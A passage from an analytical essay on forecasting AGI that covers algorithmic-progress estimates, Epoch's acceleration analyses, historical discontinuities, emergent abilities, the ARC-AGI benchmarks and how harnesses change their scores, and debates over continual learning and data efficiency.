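Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A transformer with older components improved with scale at almost the same rate as the modern one, so the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM came from its basic design.

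An advantage grows in this way when two methods follow scaling laws with different exponents. Suppose the removable part of the loss falls with compute C as C^(−0.08) for the old method and C^(−0.10) for the new one. To match the old method at compute C, the new one needs compute proportional to C^0.8, so its advantage grows as C^0.2. A 100,000-fold increase in compute then makes the advantage ten times larger, without any improvement to either method.

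Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the switch from LSTMs to transformers produced a 352-fold gain. Dividing compute better between model size and data, as DeepMind's researchers proposed in 2022, multiplied that gain by 3.7. The other changes in the calculation multiplied it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which treats each doubling as equal, the first two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain and the transformer alone for 72 per cent.

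Estimates of smooth growth come from comparing models from different years and attributing to algorithms any improvement that added compute does not explain. Gundlach and colleagues compare their total with the best-known of these estimates, a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or a doubling every eight months, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Their total implies growth of 2.1 times a year instead of 2.8. Outside language, Katja Grace found in 2013 that algorithms for chess, Go and physics simulations improved in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve over several years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes her result and her warning that fast-moving problems are easier to notice and measure.

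A single invention can produce a smooth curve of algorithmic progress. Developers have multiplied the compute of notable models by about 4.1 each year, so if the transformer's advantage grows with compute, that one invention from 2017 will look like new algorithmic progress every year. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with ever-larger transformers that run only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow when measured against an ordinary transformer, because they are always about twice as efficient as one.

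This matters for scheduling because planners often assume that algorithms would keep improving if spending stopped growing. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, through cheaper hardware, the same relation would cut the 63 per cent to about 15 per cent. Effective compute would then grow much more slowly than the 4.5-fold a year that Genewein and colleagues' figures imply.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the evidence of scale dependence as conclusive but offers another explanation for it. Developers may have found algorithms that help at large scale because they were scaling up and needed them. If compute stopped growing, they might instead look for and find algorithms that help at a fixed scale.

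The exact multipliers are not very reliable, because they are extrapolated from tiny models to training runs that used far more compute. Few researchers have worked on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and includes no experiments on data quality. But the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25 per cent.

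### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at 15.5 points a year compared with 8.3. Epoch took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, kept the 17 that had set a record, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. It tried 5,000 dates for the break and chose 8 April 2024, which left the smallest squared errors.

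Epoch then redrew its data at random many times and repeated the fit. In the middle 90 per cent of results, the speed-up was between 1.3 and 3.1 times, and the break fell between March 2023 and 19 August 2024. The range of dates ends before o1-preview came out, which seems to rule out reasoning models as the cause.

However, a fit made of two lines that have to meet cannot show a sudden jump. If scores jump in September, the best-fitting line starts climbing before then. This seems to have happened with Epoch's scores. The record rose 6.5 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, then 10 points in under seven months to the full o1 in December.

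Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a method that allows for jumps. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to early results on four measures and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures (Epoch's own index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests), the best predictor was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

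The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. Epoch could have missed a change because it has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

Reasoning models are the most likely cause of the acceleration, but several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the results nearly as well as a single break did. Laboratories also increased reinforcement learning and thinking time over the same few months, so the data cannot separate their effects. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* cautions that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break. The three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers, so the burst may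 have been narrower than the index suggests.

Extending the old line from April 2024 would have produced a forecast about 11 points too low by November 2025, an error equal to 16 months of progress at the old rate. That error is serious in a five-year plan but small in a dispute over decades. If progress comes in bursts, gains should also fade once the easy ones are gone. They had not faded by September 2026, when the index was still rising by about 14 points a year.

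### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship size to chess programs. The researchers extended each trend at its past rate and measured a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 and grew by 2 a year, and five years later a new machine reached 800. That increase would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large, and judged whether each was clearly distinguishable from the noise in the earlier trend.

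Twenty of the 38 trends contained a jump of at least ten years, but only ten events, including the atomic bomb, produced a clear jump of more than a hundred years. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump that AI Impacts puts at roughly 7,000 years. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to jump, so clear jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole.

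Neither of the two AI trends in the sample had a jump of even ten years. The network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest was only a few years ahead of a very short trend, and chess programs were never more than about five years ahead of theirs.

The gains from the transformer and reasoning models also look small by this standard. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, which is about one year's growth in effective compute by Genewein and colleagues' figures. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM at 2017 levels of compute was about 77-fold, or roughly four years of algorithmic progress at 2.8 times a year.

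AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) concludes that large jumps in progress are rare and finds no compelling argument that AGI would be an exception. It considers the argument that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, whose discovery would take AI most of the way to AGI in one step. The researchers reply that large jumps have remained rare even though people have invented many simple things. They still treat the question as open because many other thinkers disagree.

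*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) is better evidence against a sudden arrival of AGI than for a predictable one, because it counts progress that came early but does not count stalls. For example, it describes how Egypt's pyramids rose to 146.5 metres within about a century. Nobody then built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, a stall the study does not count.

Grace also noticed that a jump often marks the start of a faster trend. Fifteen of the trends changed speed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, are an example. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin. After a discovery in 1987, the record temperature began rising by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41. The 2024 acceleration in AI resembles this on a much smaller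 scale, with a modest jump followed by faster growth.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Abilities may not rise smoothly even if loss falls smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. For instance, the smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, but the 13-billion-parameter version began to manage it. Wei and colleagues used "emergent" for abilities that only larger models had, and argued that nobody could predict these abilities by extrapolating from small models.

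Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring created most of these jumps. Many tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Suppose an answer has ten digits and a model's accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 60 per cent to 70, 80 and 90. Its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.6 per cent to 3, 11 and 35, which looks like a sudden jump. More than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit in arithmetic, the scores rose gradually.

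Later research supported parts of both positions. Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by loss instead of size and found that, on some tests, models scored no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Snell and colleagues (2024) found that training small models directly on a task makes the jump appear earlier. In some cases, this let them predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute, which is about one year's growth in training compute for notable models.

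Partial credit helps forecasters more than users, because a customer who needs all ten digits cannot use an answer with nine right. Usefulness can therefore jump while the underlying skill rises steadily. Grace describes the same effect in aviation. Aeroplanes gained speed and range gradually, but they could not break the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one first had the range to cross nonstop and flew about four times as fast as the best liners. She thinks anyone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted the similar jump that intercontinental missiles caused in 1957.

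Researchers can also miss a good idea if it works only above a certain scale. Wei and colleagues found that writing out steps helped only very large models, of roughly 100 billion parameters, so a researcher who tried it on the models of 2018 would probably have given up on it. Gundlach and colleagues similarly warn, based on their own results, that limits on compute could delay the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use.

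### Do many small bursts make a smooth trend?

Supporters of steady progress can argue that even if ideas arrive in bursts, enough bursts will average out. If bursts of equal size arrive independently at a known average rate, the typical relative error in a forecast of their total is one divided by the square root of the expected number. With 100 bursts expected in five years, that error is 10 per cent, which is good enough for planning, but with four it is 50 per cent. If one burst is expected, there is a 37 per cent chance that none will come.

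Averaging smooths progress less when the bursts differ in size. In Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, one change supplied 72 per cent of the gain, another 16 per cent, and the rest shared 12 per cent. The squares of these shares add up to about 0.55, so the progress was about as concentrated as if 1.8 equal bursts had produced it. Yet the yearly estimates looked smooth, because growing compute spread the transformer's benefits over many years. A smooth record can therefore result from companies spending more and more on one good idea, so it is weak evidence of how soon the next will come.

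Supporters can fairly object that those figures stop at 2023 and cover only the first phase of training. Reasoning models came later, and developers have built better practice environments and tools for agents. Counting these advances would make bursts more frequent and the averaging more reliable, though nobody has yet measured them with the same method.

More bursts would not help if they all improved the same abilities, because AGI needs every one of its required abilities. Suppose four are missing and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of arriving within five years. On average two will arrive, and the index will probably keep rising, but the chance of getting all four is only about 6 per cent. To schedule AGI from the average, a planner would have to show that recent bursts have also been improving the missing abilities.

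## The ARC-AGI tests of generalisation

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, built a test of whether AI systems could learn an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, an ability he thought they lacked. Results on the test, now called ARC-AGI-1, and its two successors show how long one supposed barrier to generalisation lasted and how well anyone predicted when AI systems would overcome it.

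### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that a high score at a board game or video game is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can "buy" it with unlimited training data or enough knowledge built in by hand. A system can reach almost any level of skill this way while hardly generalising at all. The owner of the line-fitting program who collects examples near 20, then near 30, is using training data in this way.

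Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. They are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by this definition.

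In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, one speaker doubts that efficient learning is everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. Whether it is the whole of intelligence or only a sign of it matters for AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that needed a thousand times as much practice as a person would fail that definition, but it could still end up doing nearly all cognitive work if somebody supplied the practice.

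In the ARC-AGI tests, a solver has to learn only the rule of each puzzle and can forget it afterwards. As *PotARCin* (2026) makes clear, the tests therefore do not measure continual learning, which means learning from experience after deployment and retaining what was learned.

### How the puzzles resist memorisation

Chollet designed 1,000 puzzles by hand and kept some of them hidden, according to *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The puzzles need no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as the idea that an object holds together when it moves.

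Here is an invented puzzle of the same kind. In the first example, the starting grid has a blue shape of five cells on the left and a red shape of two cells on the right, and only the blue shape remains afterwards. The rule could be to keep blue, to delete red, to keep the shape on the left or to keep the larger shape. In the second example, the blue shape on the left has three cells and the red shape on the right has six, and only the red one remains. The first three guesses are now wrong, so the rule is probably to keep the largest shape. The test grid has a green shape of four cells, a yellow one of seven and a blue one of two, so the answer is a grid with only the yellow shape.

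Memorising this puzzle would not help a program much with the next one, where the shapes might fall to the bottom of the grid or complete a pattern. Two or three examples are also too few for the usual kind of training, which needs thousands.

### ARC-AGI-1 and the jump of 2024

The first public contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. LLMs did much worse. According to a statement by Chollet reprinted in Willison (2024), GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that GPT-4.5, a far larger model, reached only about 10 per cent, while people scored above 95.

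In June 2024 Chollet discussed these results with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast* recounts that Patel asked three times why the best LLM would not master the test within a year. Chollet replied that only experiment could settle this, but he doubted that scaling LLMs would do it and thought existing methods had plateaued. He also said that year that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", because it had drawn the industry into LLMs. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted the remark in October 2026, after Chollet had revised several of his expectations.

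Two changes in method raised the scores within six months of the podcast. Teams in the foundation's 2024 contest used test-time training, which adjusts a network's parameters using the examples in each new puzzle before the network answers. The foundation gives 53.5 per cent as the best result on the private puzzles, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists an entry at 55.5 per cent. On 20 December 2024, Chollet announced the results of o3, OpenAI's successor to the reasoning model o1. It scored 75.7 per cent within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation.

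Chollet called this a "step-function increase" and said that all intuitions about AI would need updating. He also disclosed that OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public training puzzles. In January 2025, in another statement that Willison collects, he described ARC-AGI-1 as the simplest possible test of its kind. He wrote that failing it showed a near-total inability to adapt, while passing it showed only that the ability was above zero.

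### ARC-AGI-2

The foundation released a second version in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but made the puzzles harder by applying several rules at once or in sequence. People spent an average of about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds on one from the second. More than 400 people without special training tried the new puzzles and scored 60 per cent on average. At least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts.

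*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports the April 2025 result for o3 at its medium setting. At higher settings, the model ran out of time or failed to respond on most of the puzzles.

The 2025 contest limited how much computing power an entry could use. An Nvidia team won with 24 per cent, using a small model of 4 billion parameters and large numbers of artificial puzzles. Commercial models had no such limit. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored above 90 per cent on both versions, at a cost per puzzle that Alberto calls negligible in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

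### ARC-AGI-3 and its human baseline

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what each action does or what counts as winning, so the player has to find out by experiment. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The foundation scores how efficiently a player learns. If people typically complete a level in h actions and an AI takes a actions, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level. An AI that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. An AI that needs fewer actions than people can score slightly more than 100 per cent on a level, which helps to offset a low score on another. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, a system that matched people on the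 first two levels and then got stuck would score (1 + 2)/15, or 20 per cent. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking for longer between moves does not lower a model's score.

The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level, which was the condition for accepting the game. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. A score of 100 per cent therefore requires matching a typical successful player on every level, which most people would not do. Alberto writes that people reliably score above 90 per cent, but OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

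The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a stricter baseline used at launch, which was the second-best of the ten players. The foundation relaxed the baseline in April, which made the best score at release 0.5 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 later scored 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 per cent. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.16 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September.

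### Why Astra has two scores

On the same day Astra also scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls the model's inputs, memory and available actions. An LLM keeps nothing between requests by itself, so the harness has to send it a record of the game so far before each move.

With the foundation's Standard harness, a model can carry forward notes that it writes in its visible reply, but it loses the private reasoning behind them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) found that the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each screen takes up at least 4,096 characters, so the record could hold about 40 screens, but people take about 50 actions to finish at least one level. With both limits, the model had to work out the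 game again at nearly every move.

The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the record grows too long, the system summarises it (OpenAI calls this compaction) instead of cutting off the beginning. With similar settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. That score was fairly close to OpenAI's estimate of 48 per cent for the average person, though OpenAI had an interest in showing that the official score understated its model's ability.

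The Hacker News user intenex noted that the scorecard published with Astra included an estimate of about 30 per cent for Sol with this kind of harness. Readers can use that figure to separate the effect of the harness from that of the model.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 per cent | About 30 per cent (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 per cent | 99.9 per cent |

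Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 with Sol's 7.8, which attributes the harness's effect to the new model. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this comparison. But the table also shows a large improvement from Sol to Astra with the same harness.

Memory seems to have helped Astra more than long reasoning did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter and the reasoning setting at "none". With the Standard harness, it scored 35.2 per cent at that setting and 17.5 per cent at the next one up, so more reasoning did not always help when the model did not retain it. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at $18,817 against $26,098 for the best run with the Standard harness. The adapter run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set, while the foundation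 paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

A harness can also contain a strategy, which makes the score a much weaker measure of the model. Researchers at Duke University wrote a harness after studying a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0 on another, which the strategy did not suit. Chollet told critics that such scaffolding is human intelligence that the model merely carries out, according to a summary of his reply in eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*.

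His objection is right about the Duke harness but weak against the adapter, which contains no advice about the games and only lets the model keep what it has worked out. The human testers could also remember their reasoning between moves. So 99.9 per cent is the better figure for comparing Astra with people, and 62.7 per cent is better for comparing it with other companies' models under the same conditions. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* objects that competitors cannot use OpenAI's adapter, which is a good reason not to compare Opus 5's 30.16 per cent with Astra's 99.9.

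Strands Agents, a software vendor, claims an even higher score for Opus 5 in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* and credits the result to its own harness. However, outside developers can normally run only the 25 public games, and the foundation has released a program that scores 100 per cent on those by replaying human moves.

### Did the barrier fall, or did developers train for the test?

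On one reading, the barrier was real but applied only to LLMs that answered without reasoning first. Their scores rose from 0 to 5 per cent in four years of rapid scaling, while models that reasoned first reached 75.7 per cent within months of their introduction. The foundation reports that as of March 2026 the newest LLMs still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 without reasoning first. Chollet was therefore right that scaling alone would not be enough, but he was too pessimistic about LLMs, since developers built o3 by training an LLM further.

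The other reading is that the models gained the skill through heavy training on similar puzzles, as Chollet had warned in 2019. A laboratory can have a model generate new puzzles, solve them, check the answers by program and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, few of the test's hidden puzzles will be unfamiliar. The foundation believes that this has happened with the first two versions, whether or not the laboratories intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model the puzzles as grids of digits, without mentioning the test or what the digits stood for. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the test's colour scheme.

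A very small model provides further evidence that a high score on ARC-AGI-1 is possible without general ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters that was trained only on ARC puzzles and can do nothing else. It solved about 76 per cent of a public ARC-AGI-1 set, which is close to o3's first score, though on a different set of puzzles. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one chip. On ARC-AGI-2, the model solved about 17 per cent.

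o3's score fell from above 75 per cent on the first version of the test to 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, partly because the new puzzles were harder. People needed ten times as long to solve them and got many more answers wrong, and a model that makes errors at a fixed rate per step loses most of its marks on long puzzles. The drop looks like the strongest evidence that developers had trained for the format, but scores would have fallen to some extent without such training. Exposure to the puzzles was also not enough for a high score. GPT-4o scored 5 per cent on the first version, although its training data probably included the public puzzles, which had been online for years.

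Training for the format should help less with ARC-AGI-3. Its designers rejected games that were too similar, checking whether one short program could solve two of them. They also made the private games harder than the public ones and different in kind. Astra earned its scores on a private set. Its moves do not look like guesswork, since with the adapter it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. By contrast, the winner of a trial contest in 2025 explored widely in the hope of finding a win, and scored 12.58 per cent on hidden games.

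ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could finish the games. It now finds that once a leading model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Astra's notes contain compact descriptions of each game's objects and rules, in a shorthand the model invented as it played. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomed these as the kind of symbolic model he had long argued for. He accepted that Astra was probably a real advance, but said that the key question was how robust the ability is, and that outsiders knew little about how the system works.

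OpenAI could have had Astra practise on thousands of invented games of the same general type, and nobody could tell from the score whether it did. In February 2026 Chollet predicted that results would rise fast if the big laboratories targeted the third version "like they did for ARC-2". The private games that Astra played also pass through the developers' servers during testing, which creates a small risk of leaks. The foundation has another 55 games, kept more securely for its contest, and a high score on those would be better evidence of generalisation.

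In April 2026, however, when every model still scored below 1 per cent, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. His foundation took the same position in September, when it called Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation. It said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, because the games are closed, follow fixed rules and lack the complexity of the real world.

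The two readings are compatible. Reasoning let models learn from practice puzzles in a way that earlier LLMs could not, and large amounts of practice then probably raised the scores further. The foundation says that reasoning models can now automate work in any field where the underlying model knows enough and a program can check the answers exactly. If so, models can now solve unfamiliar puzzles of a familiar type, but it is still unclear how well they do on types that nobody has prepared them for.

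The low scores at each launch do not settle that question. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI", so the benchmark's designers were looking for tasks that the models of the day would fail. Anyone who looks for weaknesses in a system, or in a person, will find some. A fairer test would choose new types of puzzle without regard to how AI does on them and run each model once, on the day of release.

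### What the intervals can date

ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years and one month, from its publication to o3's announcement. ARC-AGI-2 lasted at most 16 months before a model passed 90 per cent, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months if one accepts the adapter's score. These times are for commercial models. Under the contests' computing limits, nobody had reached the 85 per cent target on either of the first two versions by the end of 2025.

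A model reached 85 per cent on ARC-AGI in December 2024. A straight line through the earlier scores, 0 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5 per cent for GPT-4o in 2024, would have put that result in 2088.

People who gave dates did better, but they too expected slower progress than occurred. For the first version, Patel came closest by suggesting a year, though he put it as a question. o3 took six months. For the second, the sceptical essay *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* gave AI systems some hope of a high score "within the next few years". Chollet expected the third to last about a year, depending on how directly laboratories targeted it. After Astra's result, he wrote that progress had been about twice as fast as he had expected. In July 2026, Alberto extended the trend and arrived at a date at the end of the year, which was about four months too late.

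Each version lasted between a quarter and two-fifths as long as the one before. If the pattern continued, a fourth test would last roughly six to ten weeks, but three intervals are too few to support a trend, and they partly reflect how much attention the tests received. The first contest offered $20,000, while by 2026 the prizes came to $2 million and the leading laboratories were following their scores closely. Reasoning models also already existed when the third version came out, whereas the first version's interval includes the time it took to invent them.

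The recent intervals may still help forecast progress on similar abilities. If somebody can turn a missing ability into thousands of short tasks that a program can grade, the record suggests that developers may need only a year or so to get high scores. That estimate assumes that present methods can learn the tasks, which was false of ARC-AGI-1 for most of its history.

Applying the estimate to the foundation's next subjects would be much riskier. In September the foundation was considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI can improve itself. A new scientific idea has no answer key, so developers could not generate a million solved examples for a model to practise on, and nobody yet knows how long such a test would last.

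## Continual learning and data efficiency, the abilities said to be missing

Many critics of LLMs think the missing ability is continual learning. An accountant who forgot every client overnight would never become very good at the job, whereas a player of the ARC-AGI games can forget each game as soon as it ends. Other critics stress data efficiency, or how little experience a system needs to learn something new. A system could have either ability without the other. It might keep learning for as long as it runs and still need 10,000 examples of each new task, or it might learn a task from three examples and forget it within a day.

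### Why a deployed model does not keep what it learns

Training changes an LLM's parameters, or weights, and the developer then freezes them. Anything a user tells the model afterwards goes into its context, the text it can read while it writes an answer. The model can pick up a rule or a format from the context within seconds, an ability called in-context learning. But the context has a maximum length, and the model loses the information in it when the session ends.

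*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares LLMs to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new lasting ones. An LLM has what it learned in training and what is in its current context, but nothing moves from the context into the weights.

Training the model further to remedy this tends to damage what it already knows. For example, when the program that can only fit straight lines is trained on the squares of 10, 11 and 12, it gives 121.7 for 11, close to the correct 121. After retraining on only the squares of 19, 20 and 21, it gives about 401 for 20 but only 41 for 11. It loses accuracy on 11 because it has only two numbers to adjust, and fitting the new squares changes both.

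Training a neural network on something new can make it lose what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, in a small network that learned to add one to other numbers and then forgot how when it learned to add two. An LLM has far more parameters than that network, but ordinary training still adjusts most of them for every new fact. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues, working at Meta and Berkeley, taught a small LLM some new facts and retested it on general-knowledge questions. Ordinary training cut its score on those questions by 89 per cent. A method that changed only the few parameters most specific to the new facts cut it by 11 per cent, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

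Developers can also prevent forgetting by training on the old and new data together, but Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, consider this to require too much computation for frequent updates. Somebody also has to decide what the model should learn. A week of an agent's work leaves a long record with many mistakes, and a model trained on all of it would learn those mistakes along with the useful lessons.

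### How much data a child needs

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many.

LeCun objects that this comparison leaves out what children see. He estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second. That comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much as the text used to train the largest LLMs at the time. But much of this visual data is repetitive, and children born blind learn to speak and reason without it, so sight cannot explain how children learn language from far fewer words than LLMs are trained on.

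Evolution might account for some of the difference. Hundreds of millions of years of selection produced the structure of a newborn's brain, while an LLM starts from random numbers. However, the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, and only part of that concerns the brain. The genome is too small to hold a library of facts, but it could easily hold a better method of learning, which the critics say AI lacks.

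The comparison is also unfair to the models because they learn much more than a 13-year-old does, including how to write in forty languages and explain the tax law of several countries. Models need much less text to learn only grammar and basic language understanding. In the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, the best entries trained on at most 100 million words and did better on its tests than some models trained on trillions.

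For forecasting AGI, it is more useful to compare how an adult and a trained model each handle something new. Models do far better here than you would expect from the amount of data they were trained on, since they can infer the rule of an ARC puzzle from two or three examples. Data is still a problem for skills that require practice when there are few chances to practice. Nobody can generate a million examples of how one hospital handles its difficult patients, the way a laboratory can generate a million programming problems.

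### Could a model learn a new field from its notes?

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) says that most discussions of LLMs define continual learning too narrowly, as a problem of losing track of information. His example of real continual learning is AlphaZero, a program that started from random parameters and became an expert at chess and Go by playing against itself. Each thing it learned became a basis for learning the next. He argues that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert, because the expert has spent twenty years learning to understand such notes.

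Byrnes's main argument is that the only practical way to get the result of a million learning steps is to run them. Suppose a transformer is trained to predict each move another program makes as it learns an Atari game by trial and error over a million steps. The transformer's developers then freeze its weights and give it a new game. To imitate the learner, it would have to reproduce, with fixed weights, what the other program did by changing its weights a million times. A learner that could search through every possible program would eventually find the other program's learning rule, but training a transformer finds only the closest match that a transformer with fixed weights can produce.

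LLMs learn mainly by imitating human text, so he thinks they can imitate someone who has studied a subject for a month but cannot change as that person did during the month. He suggests testing this by training an LLM on text that contains no linear algebra, putting several textbooks on the subject into its context, and asking it to solve problems that go beyond them. He predicts that it would fail.

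His reason is that a transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the results of the layers before it. Concepts also build on one another, as eigenvectors do on matrices and matrix multiplication. If a field requires a longer chain of new concepts than the layers allow, the model cannot work through it in one pass. The model starts from the same weights with every token, whereas a student who spends a month on the textbook changes her brain as she goes, so the early concepts become familiar and she can build on them.

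A commenter on the essay replies that a model can write down what it has worked out and take that text back in at the first layer. Reasoning models already get past the limit on layers this way. The commenter thinks a model could write an explanation of matrices suited to its early layers, then use it to understand the next idea. Byrnes answers that such notes are only more textbook material, which the model still has to understand in one pass. The commenter accepts that current models would fail the linear algebra test but expects that reinforcement learning could teach later ones to write better notes.

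Byrnes makes a good case that learning through notes is inefficient, but he does not prove it impossible, because he assumes the disputed point that no notes could make a hard idea quick to grasp. GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for the objects and rules in ARC-AGI-3 games, which is a small example of notes that a model could build on from one level to the next. But a game with a dozen rules is much shallower than linear algebra, and nobody had run Byrnes's experiment when he proposed it. He expects somebody to invent real continual learning eventually, and he says his argument does not rule out LLMs leading to superintelligence.

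### Other accounts of what is missing

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, objects more broadly to learning by imitation. He said on Patel's podcast in September 2025 that LLMs learn what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent must learn what will happen when it acts. An agent with a goal can check each prediction against the result and correct itself. An LLM in ordinary use gets no such feedback, so in Sutton's view it has nothing to learn from. He wants agents that learn from their own actions throughout their lives, with no separate training phase.

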